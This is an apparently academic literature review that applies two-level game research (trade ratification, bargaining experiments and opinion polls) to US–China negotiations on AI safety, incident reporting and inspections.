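The first broad test of Putnam's theory was a book of eleven case studies, *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), which he edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson. Evans concluded that leaders seldom tried to get better terms by limiting their own freedom to compromise, and that the tactic usually failed when they did.

Helen Milner's chapter compared British–American talks on oil and on civil aviation in the 1940s. American oil producers opposed the oil agreement, and the Senate never approved it. The two governments concluded the aviation agreement in 1946 without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. The comparison favors the theory that the need for domestic ratification limits what states can agree on, though the two industries also wanted different things. The case studies also rely on judgments of what each country would have ratified, made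 by researchers who knew how the talks had ended.

Studies with large samples more clearly support the idea that domestic hurdles prevent agreements. Edward Mansfield, Milner and Jon Pevehouse (2007) studied pairs of countries over the second half of the twentieth century and found that they were less likely to sign trade agreements when they had more veto players. Their measure relied on formal institutions and political parties, so it would miss an agency that refuses to share information about AI accidents.

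In a sample of 198 trade negotiations, talks took longer when the planned agreement went well beyond what the countries had accepted before, but only among democracies. We would expect this pattern if leaders worry about voters. Because China is not a democracy, the finding does little to explain why its talks with the United States are slow.

The evidence on divided government in the United States is weaker. Susanne Lohmann and Sharyn O'Halloran (1994) found more trade protection when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress. They attributed this to Congress giving the president less freedom to negotiate. David Karol (2000) disputed their finding and found no general effect.

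Fredriksson and Gaston (2000) used survival analysis to study how quickly countries ratified the 1992 climate convention, and found that countries with more civil liberties ratified sooner. Voters in more democratic countries may want the agreement, even though their governments may also face more domestic hurdles. The convention also required little of most countries, so legislatures had less to object to.

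*On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* treats negotiation and ratification as separate periods because a government can spend time winning approval before or after it signs. Moser and Rose measured time only until governments announced a deal, so a legislature's years-long delay in ratifying it would not appear in their results.

Domestic ratification hurdles don't reliably win governments better terms. Simon Hug and Thomas König (2002) studied the European Union's Amsterdam Treaty and found that governments with tighter ratification constraints were more successful at removing proposals they disliked. Stefanie Bailer and Gerald Schneider found little sign of such an advantage in ordinary EU lawmaking. Blocking a proposal may be easier than winning a concession, since one objection is enough to block it in a treaty negotiation.

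Elections can help a negotiator too. Stephanie Rickard and Teri Caraway (2014) found that International Monetary Fund (IMF) loans came with lighter conditions on labor policy when governments negotiated them in the six months before an election. The IMF wanted borrowing governments to survive politically, or at least to carry out the program. China has no comparable reason to offer easier terms to an American president before the midterms.

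### How far trade results carry over to AI

Simonelli's result is a reason not to apply trade research directly to AI safety, since the same feature shortened most talks but lengthened those on security. The two subjects also differ in how easily violations are detected, which affects delay. Exporters notice and complain when a foreign government breaks a tariff promise, while a dangerous training run can stay secret. The trade datasets also don't measure cooperation from agencies, which matters more to an incident channel than a vote in the legislature.

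Findings about the bargaining itself should carry over best to AI talks. Adding countries with different interests makes a common text harder to write on any subject, and a temporary commitment is less risky than a permanent one, whether it covers tariffs or AI accidents. Findings about voters and legislatures are less useful while governments make only political promises on AI.

No large sample of AI dialogues exists to test these claims. Suppose there were six, of which three needed an agency's consent and three didn't. If all three that needed consent stalled and none of the others did, chance would produce that pattern one time in 20, so even a perfect result would only just reach the usual standard of statistical significance. If two of the three that needed consent stalled and one of the others did, chance would produce a pattern at least that strong half the time.

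### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experiments can isolate private information, which researchers cannot observe directly in real talks. Robert Forsythe, John Kennan and Barry Sopher (1991) had pairs of people bargain over a sum of money whose size only one of them knew.

Forsythe and his colleagues studied bargaining games in which two players divided a sum that only one of them knew. Talks failed more often in games where the larger possible sum, multiplied by its probability, exceeded the smaller one. Suppose the sum is $6 or $2 with equal probability, and the player who knows the amount will accept an even split but no worse. The other player can always get $1 by asking for it, but if she always asks for $3, she gets it half the time and averages $1.50. She should therefore ask for $3, even though the talks will fail whenever the sum is $2.

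Colin Camerer, Gideon Nave and Alec Smith (2019) gave pairs of players ten seconds to agree on how to divide a sum between $1 and $6. Only one player knew the amount, and pairs failed to agree more often when it was smaller. A government whose agencies will agree to very little is in the position of the informed player when the sum is small.

In another experiment, John Kagel, Hankyoung Sung and Eyal Winter (2010) had small committees divide money, with and without a member who could veto any proposal. Committees with a veto player took longer to decide, and members without a veto were more willing to compromise than those with one. This fits Schelling's argument that a negotiator can gain from being unable to concede, as well as his warning about deadlock. However, the veto players in the experiment bargained for themselves, while a senator or agency that can block an international agreement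 usually doesn't take part in the negotiations.

The experiment by Peter Carnevale, Dean Pruitt and Scott Britton (1979) was closer to a two-level game because its negotiators represented someone else. Those whose constituents watched them bargained harder and reached worse joint outcomes, which supports holding the difficult part of AI talks in private. But ten seconds in a laboratory can't be converted into months of diplomacy, so these experiments are better evidence of what causes delay than of how much delay to expect.

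### What the public would accept

American support for working with China on AI depends on whether the poll question mentions losing the lead. In September 2026, YouGov polled 1,000 registered voters for ReThink Media and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. According to China Review News Agency, 85 percent preferred working with China on AI risks to winning the race as soon as possible. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from the same month that mentioned the possibility of losing the lead. Two other polls presented the choice differently, one in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and the other an AP-NORC survey described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

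| Poll | What people had to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Sept 2026 | Working with China on AI risks, or winning the race quickly | 85% for working with China |
| Politico, Sept 2026 | Slowing down to reduce the risk, at the cost of possibly falling behind | Split |
| Fox News, Dec 2025 | Careful development, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care |
| AP-NORC, Oct 2026 | Each goal rated separately | About 80% called human control highly important; slightly under half said so of competing with China |

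In the Politico poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were divided over giving up some of the lead to prevent it. The YouGov question presented cooperation without stating a tradeoff. Wording matters a good deal even on a domestic subject. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight versions of the question.

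Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that 84 to 88 percent of Americans supported arms control talks with Russia and China but knew little about specific agreements. An opponent could probably reduce such support quickly by explaining what a particular agreement would require the United States to concede. Selling chips to China already seems to be an unpopular concession. In a May 2026 poll reported in OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026), seven in ten Americans wanted to stop companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. The same share would lower tariffs if China bought more farm goods, so voters seem much more willing to make a deal over farm goods than over chips.

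Many Americans want their country to lead in AI but would still trust other countries to help manage it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults from the spring of 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or higher, and the same share rated their worry about Chinese leadership that high. Among those who named someone they would trust to manage advanced AI, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership, though the most common single answer overall was "none of the above".

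A multinational partnership does not have to include China. Parallel surveys in the United States and China found that respondents in each country trusted their own government most on AI and the other country's least.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a proposal to measure how each one affects people's choices. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented AI regulations. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if its aim was safety instead of innovation, about four times the effect of making it international instead of national. Support for international rules was stronger for military AI.

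The preference for international rules did not extend to the United States or China, the two countries that matter most here. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) says the debate there is quiet because of control rather than consent, so Chinese survey answers may also be guarded. But the Chinese government officially wants the United Nations to lead on AI, so respondents who preferred national rules weren't simply repeating its position.

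People who fear AI don't always want limits on it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries including the United States and China, found that those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Some respondents may have feared that an enemy would use military AI first.

### Verification and who signs

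Very few survey experiments test how inspections affect support for an AI agreement. A University of Maryland survey comes closest. After hearing arguments for and against, 74 percent of Americans favored a treaty to ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 percent in 2024. People who approve of such an agency in principle could still object to foreign inspectors at an American laboratory.

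*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a forum post, reports a randomized experiment on forecasts of AI inspections. Some participants first had to decide whether to order a military strike to stop a national security threat. They put the chance that the United States and China would allow mutual inspections of AI laboratories within 100 years at 28 percent, compared with 23 percent for the others. These forecasts don't show whether participants wanted inspections.

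GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* found in a 2019 experiment that most messages about an arms race barely changed Americans' preferences. One message, however, led to a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, apparently by making people see that investment as incompatible with cooperation.

The person proposing an agreement may matter more than the argument for it. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks (2019) asked Americans about a hypothetical dispute with China over the Arctic, and found that a president with a hawkish reputation lost less public support for being conciliatory than a dovish one. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz (2018) argue that doves must therefore offer skeptics more, such as higher defense spending, to get arms control ratified. If the same applies to AI, a president who boasts about beating China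 but wants an agreement with it may be better placed to win support for one.

None of these surveys asked the officials whose agencies would have to run an incident channel. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with high incomes, degrees and managerial or professional jobs with everyone else. This group was less inclined to prioritize safety over innovation but did not differ in its views on international rules. However, such people are a poor substitute for intelligence officials. Researchers could show officials from the relevant agencies versions of an incident channel with different reporting deadlines and rules on sharing logs, and ask which they would approve. Recently retired officials would be easier to recruit and freer to answer, though they would no longer take the blame for a leak.
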